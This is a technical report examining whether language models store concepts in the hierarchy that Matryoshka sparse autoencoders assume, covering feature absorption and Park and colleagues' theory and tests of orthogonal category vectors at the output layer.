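# Whether language models organize concepts in the hierarchy that nested sparse dictionaries assume

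## What a nested dictionary assumes about concepts

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal states, hoping to break those states into parts that a person can name. The learned list of parts is called a dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, named after Russian nesting dolls, in which a short first section of the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the internal states without the rest. The aim is a nested dictionary with general concepts such as "animal" near the front and specific ones such as "bird" further back. This design makes most sense if language models already organize their concepts in such levels. They may not, and the training method may impose the levels regardless.

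### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, producing a running total that researchers call the residual stream. In its course notes, the Bau Lab credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea. The numbers in a token's vector at a given layer are the model's activations at that point.

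A single one of these numbers seldom means anything on its own. The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations instead. A well-known illustration, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" comes out close to "king" minus "queen": the difference is a direction for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum. If the concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are present, the hidden state is

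$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{emb}(C_i),$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(C_i)$ is the vector for concept $C_i$. The space can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition.

The sum treats the concepts as an unordered set. It leaves open whether a text about a corgi contributes one vector, for "corgi", or two, one for "dog" and one for what sets corgis apart. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". This matters here because good evidence that many concepts have directions is not yet evidence that those directions form a hierarchy.

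A sparse autoencoder takes the sum seriously and tries to recover its terms. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes one number for each latent (each unit of the dictionary), and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

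The function $\sigma$ makes almost every number zero and the rest positive. Each latent has one direction in the decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$, and its activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ sets how much of that direction is added to the sum. Training moves $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ closer to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping the number of active latents small. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, of which between 20 and 320 are active on an average token, depending on the setting. Training does not assign meanings to the latents. Researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it.

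### The problem that nesting addresses

Sparsity is used as a proxy for readability, but a dictionary with few active latents can still be hard to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure called absorption, in which a latent appears to track a general concept but does not fire on some inputs where that concept is plainly present. On those inputs, a more specific latent fires instead, and its decoder direction includes the general concept's direction. This happens because training favors using one active latent over two.

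Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names such as Mary, Jane, Sarah and Lily. If the dictionary gains a separate latent for Lily, the general one may become a latent for "all female names except Lily". They found much the same thing in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the closest counterpart did not fire on Lily or Sue, because each of those names now had its own latent. Someone who read only the larger dictionary's activations could easily conclude that the model does not class Lily with the other female names. The decoder vector of the Lily latent still contains that link, but the activations no longer show it.

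Nabeshima, in the post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reasoned that absorption depends on the specific latent always being available. If training sometimes takes the Lily latent away, the general latent has to cover Lily tokens itself, since nothing else will. Bussmann and colleagues turn this into an objective with several reconstructions in place of one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| \mathbf{x} - \left( \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})_{0:m} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} \right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

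Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of prefix lengths. For each length $m$, the decoder uses only the first $m$ latents, and the resulting squared error is added to the loss. The last term is a standard auxiliary loss that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

Their main configuration is trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 500 million tokens of text. Its prefixes contain 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Suppose the latents at positions 100, 5,000 and 40,000 are active on a token. The first contributes to all five reconstructions, the second to four, and the third only to the last, so the dictionary must make the other four as accurate as it can without the third. In the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda expected this imbalance to put broadly applicable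 concepts in the early positions and rarer, more specific ones in the later positions.

Bussmann and colleagues chose to weight all five errors equally. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same objective with only one prefix, the full list, so giving the longer prefixes more weight would move the nested version part of the way back towards it. The experimenter therefore chooses how strongly training pushes for an order, and the resulting order may partly reflect that choice rather than the language model.

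### An order of blocks, with no parents in it

The training objective of a nested dictionary sorts latents into blocks, but no term in it links one latent to another. It therefore doesn't require a "female name" latent to fire whenever a "Lily" latent does, as a tree with "Lily" under "female name" would. The Gemma configuration has five blocks, which hold 2048, 4096, 8192, 16384 and 34816 latents. The order within a block has no meaning, since swapping two latents in the same block leaves all five reconstruction errors unchanged.

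Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, likewise observe that Matryoshka training does "not modify the flat set structure" of the dictionary. Their own design modifies it by attaching a small dictionary to each latent of a top-level dictionary. The small dictionary runs only when that latent is active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, instead store, for every latent below the top layer, the index of its parent, and the network sets the child to zero if the parent is inactive. In both designs, one can look up the parent of a latent.

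Researchers have to work out the parents in a nested dictionary after training. Bussmann and colleagues' paper includes tree diagrams that link latents across ordinary dictionaries of increasing size. To draw them, they compared the activations of two latents only on tokens where the candidate child fires, scaled the score by the ratio of the two latents' peak activations, and added a link wherever the result exceeded 0.6. Researchers can apply this kind of procedure to nested dictionaries too, but the links then depend on the similarity measure and the cut-off, and the nested objective supplies neither.

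The blocks also limit how much nesting can reduce absorption. If a general latent and its specific counterpart are in the same block, every prefix that contains one contains the other, so the argument about removing the Lily latent doesn't apply to them. Nabeshima's version avoids fixed blocks by drawing ten random prefix lengths per training batch, but a weaker form of the problem remains. A prefix will rarely include one of two adjacent latents without the other, and Nabeshima suspects that this allows absorption to return.

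### Four assumptions

Bussmann and colleagues motivate the design by a mismatch between the sparsity objective, which is flat, and "the inherent hierarchical structure of real-world features". Their example is "punctuation mark", with the period, the question mark and the comma beneath it. The premise sounds harmless, and for punctuation it probably is, but to get from it to a nested dictionary one needs four separate claims:

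1. Wherever a child concept is present, its parent is present too.
2. Parent and child have directions that a dictionary can separate.
3. Concepts form a tree, or something close to a tree.
4. General concepts deserve the early places.

In Chanin and colleagues' definition of a hierarchy, the parent feature must fire every time the child feature fires. Bussmann and colleagues first tried their method on artificial data built to have this property, where a child can occur only if its parent has occurred. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments use images rather than text, lists the same property as a requirement and calls it activation implication. Its requirement on strength is looser, because the parent must be at least as strong as the child overall but not on every image. For example, a viewer can be sure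 that an image shows a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash, so the parent "tennis" may be weaker on that image than the child "tennis racket".

Implication is also easy to satisfy. Cao and colleagues found a latent in one of their own dictionaries that fired on about a fifth of all tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet most of the specific, readable latents passed the test for implying it. A latent that is nearly always on will look like the parent of almost any other, so co-activation is only useful for ruling parents out.

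A nested dictionary needs separable directions because its decoder can only add the directions of active latents together. If the latents for "dog" and "corgi" both fire, the sum is accurate only if the model's vector for a corgi is a dog part plus a remainder. Muchane and colleagues write this as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi | dog", where the last term is what is particular to corgis within the space of dogs. If a model stored corgis along a direction unrelated to dogs, an active dog latent would add an error that the corgi latent had to cancel, and firing "dog" would not improve the reconstruction from a prefix that lacked the corgi latent. This assumption also holds by construction in the artificial data, because Nabeshima gave every feature a random direction at right angles to all the others.

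The designers' own material conflicts most visibly with the assumption that concepts form a tree. When Bussmann and colleagues drew their diagrams, some latents passed the threshold with more than one parent. They showed only the best-scoring parent and acknowledged that the underlying structure is often a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a hierarchy in which a concept may have several parents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda mention a latent for Einstein whose direction might contain "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", none of which falls under another. Grandien and colleagues define a concept hierarchy as a DAG rather than a tree.

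However, the nested objective depends less on a tree structure than the word "hierarchy" implies. The objective does not specify parents, so a latent can have any number of them. Any finite directed acyclic graph can be ordered so that every parent comes before its children, and five blocks can hold chains up to five concepts deep. A pair such as "blue" and "square" is harder to accommodate. Neither concept is more general than the other, so their order in the list carries no information about levels.

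The objective rewards reducing squared error averaged over tokens, so a concept has a stronger case for an early place in the dictionary the more often it occurs and the longer its vector is. Within a single line of descent, a more general concept is at least as frequent as the concepts below it, because each child implies its parent. This need not hold across different lines. Commas surely occur more often in ordinary text than mentions of reptiles, so on frequency alone "comma" has a stronger case for an early place than "reptile", even though "comma" is the most specific concept in its own line.

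Length can upset the order even between a parent and its own child. A commenter on Nabeshima's post worked through an example. Take a parent that fires with probability 0.3 and magnitude 2, and a child that fires with probability 0.15 and magnitude 10. Leaving the parent out costs an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$, and leaving the child out costs $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The dictionary should learn the child first and fold the parent into it, which is absorption again. The commenter allowed that real language models might never produce such numbers. Still, the example separates two things that the description of the method runs together. The loss asks for latents that are useful for reconstruction early on, and one has to find out whether those are the general ones. Nabeshima's original version was open about this, in that it re-sorted the latents at every batch by squared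 activation weighted by the length of the decoder vector, a measure of contribution to the reconstruction. (Nabeshima later doubted that the sorting helped.)

### Where a hierarchy may lie

A finding that "corgi" falls under "dog" could mean at least four things. Distinguishing them makes much of the disagreement over nested dictionaries easier to follow.

A hierarchy that places "corgi" under "dog" may describe the world, where every corgi is a dog whether or not anyone writes about it. It may also describe text, where the words around "corgi" are largely words that also surround "dog". Text need not follow the world, since a long page about corgis may never use the word "dog". As a claim about the model's representation, the hierarchy would mean that the activation vector for a corgi contains a dog component. As a claim about the model's computation, it would mean that later layers use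 that component, so that removing it would change what the model does with corgis.

Bussmann and colleagues reason from the structure of real-world features to a concept of punctuation that the language model "might" use functionally. The hedge is fair because each step needs its own evidence. A model could store concepts in levels that mirror a dictionary of English without using those levels. It is also logically possible for a model to have no general component for dogs and rely on many separate facts about breeds.

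*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help to describe the statistics of the vectors, from "features of the model", which the model's own computation uses. For example, a network might treat two inputs, $x$ and $y$, as unrelated even though every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, since these are transformed inputs, and an analyst may mistake it for a feature of the model. An analyst could make the same mistake with a nested dictionary, because its loss depends on activations and their reconstructions, not on what later layers do with them. If text has levels, some trace of them could reach the activations and affect the order of the latents, even if the model doesn't use levels anywhere.

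Testing whether a model uses a direction in its computation requires an intervention, and Chanin and colleagues performed a good one for a case of absorption. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. When the model had to name the first letter, switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced its preference for S over the other letters. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to find the direction for "starts with S", removed only that direction from the "short" latent, and switched the latent off again. This had no significant effect. The vector for "short" therefore contained a "starts with S" component, which the model used to answer. This clearly demonstrates that a child's direction can contain its parent's and that the model can use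 it, though the parent here is a fact about spelling rather than a category like animals or birds, the more familiar examples of a concept hierarchy.

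## The predicted and measured geometry of categories and subcategories

If a language model stores "bird" as "animal" plus something extra, it should be possible to isolate the extra part and measure its angle to the "animal" part. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) predicts a right angle from theory and tests the prediction on hundreds of categories in two open models. Both the theory and the tests concern the output layer, the last step, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token.

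### Angles at the output layer

The stacked layers of the model turn the text so far, $x$, into one vector $\lambda(x)$, the final hidden state at the last token. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, and the dot product of the two vectors is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

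The log-odds of one token against another are the difference between their scores. Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ therefore changes the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ by $v^\top(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$, whatever the text was, and most of the theory depends on this fact.

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that the context influences and that influences the next token. Examples are whether the next word is male or female and whether it is English or French. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. These two are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

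Hidden states and unembedding vectors belong to different spaces, and the model's probabilities do not fix the angles in either. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\gamma_0$, and set

$$g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

The matrices cancel in the dot product, and the constant shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the angles between vectors change, so whether two concepts are orthogonal depends on the choice of $A$.

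The choice here comes from an earlier paper by three of the same authors, who call it the causal inner product: $A$ should put causally separable concepts at right angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) includes the intuition behind it, which is that adding the vector for one concept should steer the output toward that concept and leave the separable ones alone. Park and colleagues estimate the transformation by whitening the unembedding vectors:

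$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]).$$

The mean and covariance are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token counted once. Whitening stretches the directions in which tokens differ little and shrinks those in which they differ a lot, so that the variance is one in every direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same formula to study concepts across languages.

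### What a category vector has to do

This theory defines parent and child in terms of words. Each attribute $w$ has a set $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ of tokens. For example, $\mathcal{Y}(\text{mammal})$ includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". An attribute $z$ is subordinate to $w$ if $\mathcal{Y}(z) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(w)$, so the assumption that a child never occurs without its parent holds by definition. A contrast such as mammal against bird is subordinate to "animal" because both sides fall under it. Dog against eagle is not subordinate to mammal against bird, because dog falls under mammal and eagle falls under bird.

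Next comes the definition of a direction for a concept. A direction $\mathbf{u}_W$ represents a binary concept $W$ if, for every context $\ell$ and every $\alpha > 0$,

$$P(W = 1 \mid \ell + \alpha \mathbf{u}_W) > P(W = 1 \mid \ell), \qquad P(Z \mid \ell + \alpha \mathbf{u}_W) = P(Z \mid \ell),$$

where $Z$ is any concept that is either causally separable from $W$ or subordinate to it. The earlier paper had only the condition on separable concepts. The condition on subordinate ones brings in the hierarchy. If moving along the "animal" direction also made birds likelier relative to mammals, the direction would be a blend of "animal" and "bird", and Park and colleagues do not accept such a blend as the representation of "animal". Moving along "animal" must leave the odds of mammal against bird where they were.

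Their theorem on magnitudes follows quickly. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal direction may not change the odds between them, which means that $\mathbf{u}^\top(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat})) = 0$. Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the direction. The same reasoning applies to any two tokens that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". An animal token must have a larger dot product than a non-animal token, because adding the direction has to make animals likelier. With a suitable origin, the non-animals sit at zero:

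$$\mathbf{u}_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(w) \\ 0 & \text{if } y \notin \mathcal{Y}(w), \end{cases} \qquad b_w > 0.$$

Park and colleagues define the category vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ as the direction $\mathbf{u}_w$ scaled to length $b_w$. If several directions qualify, they take the one with the largest $b_w$. The vectors need lengths because a refinement, such as "bird" minus "animal", is the difference between two vectors, which their directions alone do not determine.

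The theorem implies that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have exactly the same dot product with the animal direction. Park and colleagues expect this to hold only approximately in trained models, with the dot products scattered around $b_w$ and 0 and a spread that is small compared with $b_w$. The same origin must also work for every category. The theorem guarantees that such an origin exists if the model has as many linearly independent category directions as dimensions, and the experiments use the average unembedding vector in its place.

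### Why a refinement is at right angles to its parent

The theorem on hierarchical orthogonality has four parts, all on the condition that the category vectors exist:

- (a) $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w \perp \boldsymbol{\ell}_z - \boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ when $z$ is subordinate to $w$. The animal vector is orthogonal to bird minus animal.
- (b) $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w \perp \boldsymbol{\ell}_{z_1} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{z_0}$ when both $z_0$ and $z_1$ are subordinate to $w$. The animal vector is orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
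- (c) $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_1} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_0} \perp \boldsymbol{\ell}_{z_1} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{z_0}$ when the contrast between $z_0$ and $z_1$ is subordinate to the contrast between $w_0$ and $w_1$. Animal minus plant is orthogonal to bird minus mammal.
- (d) $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_1} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_0} \perp \boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_2} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{w_1}$ along a chain in which $w_2$ falls under $w_1$ and $w_1$ under $w_0$. Animal minus organism is orthogonal to mammal minus animal.

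Part (a) is the claim that this report calls hierarchical orthogonality, and the others build on it. To see why it follows, consider the dot product of a refinement with each kind of token. A category vector of length $b_w$ has dot product $b_w^2$ with its own members and 0 with everything else, so

$$(\boldsymbol{\ell}_z - \boldsymbol{\ell}_w)^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_z^2 - b_w^2 & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(z) \\ -b_w^2 & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(w) \setminus \mathcal{Y}(z) \\ 0 & \text{if } y \notin \mathcal{Y}(w). \end{cases}$$

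If $z$ is "bird" and $w$ is "animal", adding the refinement makes birds more likely relative to other animals. It does not change the odds between two birds, between two other animals, or between two things that are not animals. A vector for the contrast between birds and other animals must have these effects. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector must not change the odds between birds and other animals.

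The animal vector must be orthogonal to the token difference $g(\text{sparrow}) - g(\text{dog})$. To extend this result from token differences to differences between category vectors, the proof uses the causal inner product. With that choice of coordinates, the direction that separates two groups of tokens is also the direction that steers the output from one group to the other. These directions can differ under an arbitrary choice of $A$, so orthogonality no longer follows.

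Part (b) follows from applying part (a) to two children of the same parent and subtracting. For part (c), neither mammals nor birds are plants, so adding the plant vector cannot change the odds between them either. The contrast between mammals and birds is therefore orthogonal to both the animal vector and the plant vector, and hence to their difference. For part (d), part (a) implies that the squared length of each step down a chain equals the difference between the squared lengths of the two category vectors. The squared lengths of two successive steps therefore add up to the squared length of the combined step, so the steps meet at a right angle by the converse of the Pythagorean theorem.

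### Animal and bird in two dimensions

Take $\text{animal} = (2, 0)$ and $\text{bird} = (2, 1.5)$. The refinement is $(0, 1.5)$, whose dot product with the animal vector is zero, as part (a) requires. The bird vector has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, and the cosine between animal and bird is

$$\frac{2 \times 2 + 0 \times 1.5}{2 \times 2.5} = 0.8.$$

The parent and child vectors are thus far from orthogonal, and the child's vector contains the parent's in full. Whenever part (a) holds exactly, the child's vector is longer than the parent's, and the cosine between them is the parent's length divided by the child's, here 2/2.5, or 0.8.

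This leaves two natural directions for a bird latent in a sparse autoencoder. The argument is an inference, since Park and colleagues trained no dictionaries, and it assumes that hidden activations share the geometry of the output layer. Suppose the activation for a bird is $(2, 1.5)$ and the dictionary already has an animal latent with direction $(1, 0)$. If the bird latent points along the whole bird vector, with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, it reconstructs the activation alone by firing at 2.5. The animal latent would only add error by firing too, so it stays inactive on birds, which looks like absorption. If the bird latent instead points along the refinement, with direction $(0, 1)$, reconstruction requires the animal latent to fire at 2 and the bird latent at 1.5, which looks like separation.

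Both dictionaries reconstruct the bird perfectly. Sparsity favors the one with a latent along the whole vector, because it uses one active latent where the other uses two. A prefix that contains only the animal latent favors the other dictionary, because its squared error on a bird is 2.25 if the animal latent fires at 2 and 6.25 if it does not fire. Once the animal latent fires, the bird latent only has to add the refinement. The same geometry is therefore compatible with either dictionary, so finding it in a model would not show which one a given training method will learn.

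In their discussion of sparse autoencoders, Park and colleagues describe the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" as "strongly co-linear, and potentially difficult to disentangle". They suggest representing "animal" together with the refinements "mammal" minus "animal" and "bird" minus "animal".

The theorem does not fix the angle between siblings. If "mammal" is $(2, -1.5)$, its cosine with "bird" is 0.28. If it is $(2, -2.67)$, the cosine is almost exactly zero. In both cases the refinements are at right angles to "animal", since they are vertical and "animal" is horizontal. Park and colleagues nevertheless predict that "mammal" and "bird" should be clearly similar because they share the animal component. This prediction further assumes that the model's two refinements do not point too strongly in opposite directions.

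### Categories with several values

Park and colleagues also use category vectors to represent a concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}. They represent the concept as a polytope, the convex hull of the values' vectors. This is the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors, here a triangle. They prove that the polytope is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or a tetrahedron, whenever the model can produce every possible probability distribution over the values.

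If the vectors for three values, such as mammal, bird and fish, lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, one can move toward the fish corner, orthogonal to the opposite side, without changing those odds. By part (b) of the theorem, every side of the triangle is orthogonal to the animal vector. The hierarchy then becomes a direct sum of orthogonal subspaces, with a shape for {plant, animal} in one, a shape for {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} in another, and a shape for {dog, tiger, elephant} in a third.

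In plots of Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens, the mammals, birds and fish gather around the three corners of a triangle that is nearly orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues took the word lists for these plots from ChatGPT-4 and checked them by hand, because WordNet's subcategories of "animal" include less familiar classes such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". The triangle itself is weak evidence, because three vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. Park and colleagues also note that their definition of a polytope applies just as well to unrelated concepts such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

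### Estimating the category vectors

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Google's Gemma-2B, an older model than the Gemma-2-2B on which Bussmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries. They took their categories from WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms called synsets and arranges these by "is a kind of" relations. For each synset, they collected every word in it or below it, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept the synset if at least 50 of the words were in Gemma's vocabulary. That left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely similar results.

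Some WordNet synsets have several parents, so WordNet is not a perfect tree. For these synsets, Park and colleagues used one of the parents to compute the refinement, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that fall under two headings. They also merged a parent with its child when the parent had no other children. A token's membership in a category depends on its spelling rather than its meaning, which adds some noise, since "bat" surely belongs to both the mammals and the sports equipment.

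The obvious estimate of a category vector would be the average of its members' unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction along which groups of points separate well and vary little within each group. With $g_w$ as the whitened vector of a word drawn at random from the category,

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_w = \left(\tilde{g}_w^\top \mathbb{E}(g_w)\right)\tilde{g}_w, \qquad \tilde{g}_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)}{\left\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)\right\|_2}.$$

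The formula for $\tilde{g}_w$ starts from the category's mean and turns it away from directions in which the members vary a lot. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when a matrix has none. The bracket in the formula for $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ sets the length to the members' average projection onto that direction. Many categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which makes the covariance estimate more stable by pulling it toward a simpler form. Using the plain average instead gave projections with a larger variance.

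### Held-out words

To test whether category vectors exist at all, Park and colleagues split each category's words at random, estimated the vector from 70% of them and projected the other 30% onto it. They measured

$$\frac{g(y)^\top \boldsymbol{\ell}_w}{\|\boldsymbol{\ell}_w\|_2^2},$$

which should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words.

For most of the noun synsets, the projections of held-out words averaged near 1 and those of random words near 0. Only the held-out result is really informative, because the method guarantees the other averages. The formula sets the length so that the training words average exactly 1, and random words average about 0 because the coordinates are centered on the mean of the vocabulary. When Park and colleagues randomly shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "sparrow" might receive the vector for "invoice", the projections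 of held-out words fell to about 0.

This is good evidence that a category such as "bird" has a direction that extends to birds not used to estimate it. How far it extends is less certain, because the word lists include several forms of the same word, and Park and colleagues don't describe keeping these forms on the same side of the split. "Dogs" could therefore be in the test set while "dog" is in the training set. The shuffled control does not address this overlap, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between "dog" and "dogs". The results for verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B show the same pattern.

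### Adding a parent contrast

The definition requires that moving along a parent concept's direction leaves the odds among its children unchanged. To check this, Park and colleagues took the vectors for three parent contrasts, such as plant to animal, scaled each vector to length one, and computed how adding it changes the log-odds of word pairs. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of these changes over all word pairs.

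| Parent contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Child contrast | Change in the child's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word barely change on average, which matches the prediction.

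The odds for individual pairs still change, however, whereas the exact theory allows no change for any pair. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal often rise or fall by a factor of about three. In whitened coordinates, an arbitrary direction of length one changes the log-odds of two random tokens with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The plant-to-animal direction therefore affects the choice between mammals and reptiles about as much as an unrelated direction would, which is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

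The vectors in this experiment also come from the full word lists, with no words held out. The list for "animal" includes the mammals and the reptiles, and the estimator is designed to give all the words on a list similar projections, so part of the small average change in the child contrasts comes from the fit. The test also needs no text, although Park and colleagues call it an intervention. The change in log-odds depends only on the added vector and the two tokens, so one can calculate it directly from the unembedding matrix.

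### Similarity and right angles across WordNet

Park and colleagues also compared the cosine between every pair of noun categories with the pair's closeness in WordNet, measured as $1/(1 + \text{shortest path})$. Heat maps of the two measures show clearly similar patterns. In both, parents are similar to their children, and siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" are similar to each other.

With shuffled vectors, parent and child remain similar because the words for "mammal" are also used to estimate "animal". The similarity between siblings disappears because they share few words, if any, so their similarity in the unshuffled model must come from the vectors themselves. I would give the sibling result more weight than the parent-child similarities, particularly because the theorem alone does not guarantee it.

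The test of hierarchical orthogonality measures the cosine between each parent vector and its child's refinement, which is the child vector minus the parent vector. The cosine is close to 0 across the noun synsets, as part (a) predicts, and a parallel test of part (d) gives the same result. Almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space, so Park and colleagues added a control that replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from 0. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) consider this contrast largely trivial, because subtracting an unrelated vector from the child guarantees a negative dot product with that vector.

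The shuffled control is more revealing. With all the words in use, shuffled vectors give right angles too, even though they carry no meaning. Park and colleagues explain this in an appendix with a made-up child category, {dog, sandwich, running}, and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the parent has $N_w$ words, and that all the word vectors are orthogonal to each other with squared length $d$, as random vectors in whitened coordinates nearly are. If the category vectors $v_z$ and $v_w$ are plain averages, then

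$$v_z^\top v_w = \frac{d}{N_w} = \|v_w\|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (v_z - v_w)^\top v_w = 0.$$

The right angle follows from the overlap between the lists, whatever the words mean.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew 70% of the words separately for each synset, so that the child's sample contains words missing from the parent's. The cosine stays near 0 for the real vectors but drops to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This drop follows from the same arithmetic. With 30% of the child's words missing from the parent's sample, $v_z^\top v_w$ falls to $0.7\,\|v_w\|^2$, and the cosine is between about −0.24 and −0.19 for a parent with two to three times as many words as the child.

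The real vectors do not show the drop because a bird word that is missing from the animal sample still projects onto the animal vector at about 1, which is the same result as for the held-out words. The right angle that remains is therefore evidence of shared structure, but it largely repeats the earlier finding and adds little independent support. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that the same angles appear for concepts that should not have them.

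The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centered the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts right angles only under the causal inner product. It still matters for dictionaries, because sparse autoencoders are trained using squared error in the model's ordinary coordinates. "Bird" is still "animal" plus a refinement in those coordinates, since an invertible linear map preserves sums, but the refinement need not be orthogonal to "animal".

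### From the output layer to the layers inside

The orthogonality theorem assumes that the category vectors exist, and Park and colleagues write that they do not try to explain why they would. The theorem would not apply to a model that stored each kind of bird in an unrelated direction, so such a model would not contradict it. The evidence that the vectors exist comes from the held-out words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead attributes such geometry to how often words appear near one another in text.

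Park and colleagues also say they do not address the internal structure of language models, where researchers usually train dictionaries. Their whitening uses the unembedding matrix and works only for the final layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that basing claims about intermediate layers on last-layer theory goes beyond what anyone has formally established.

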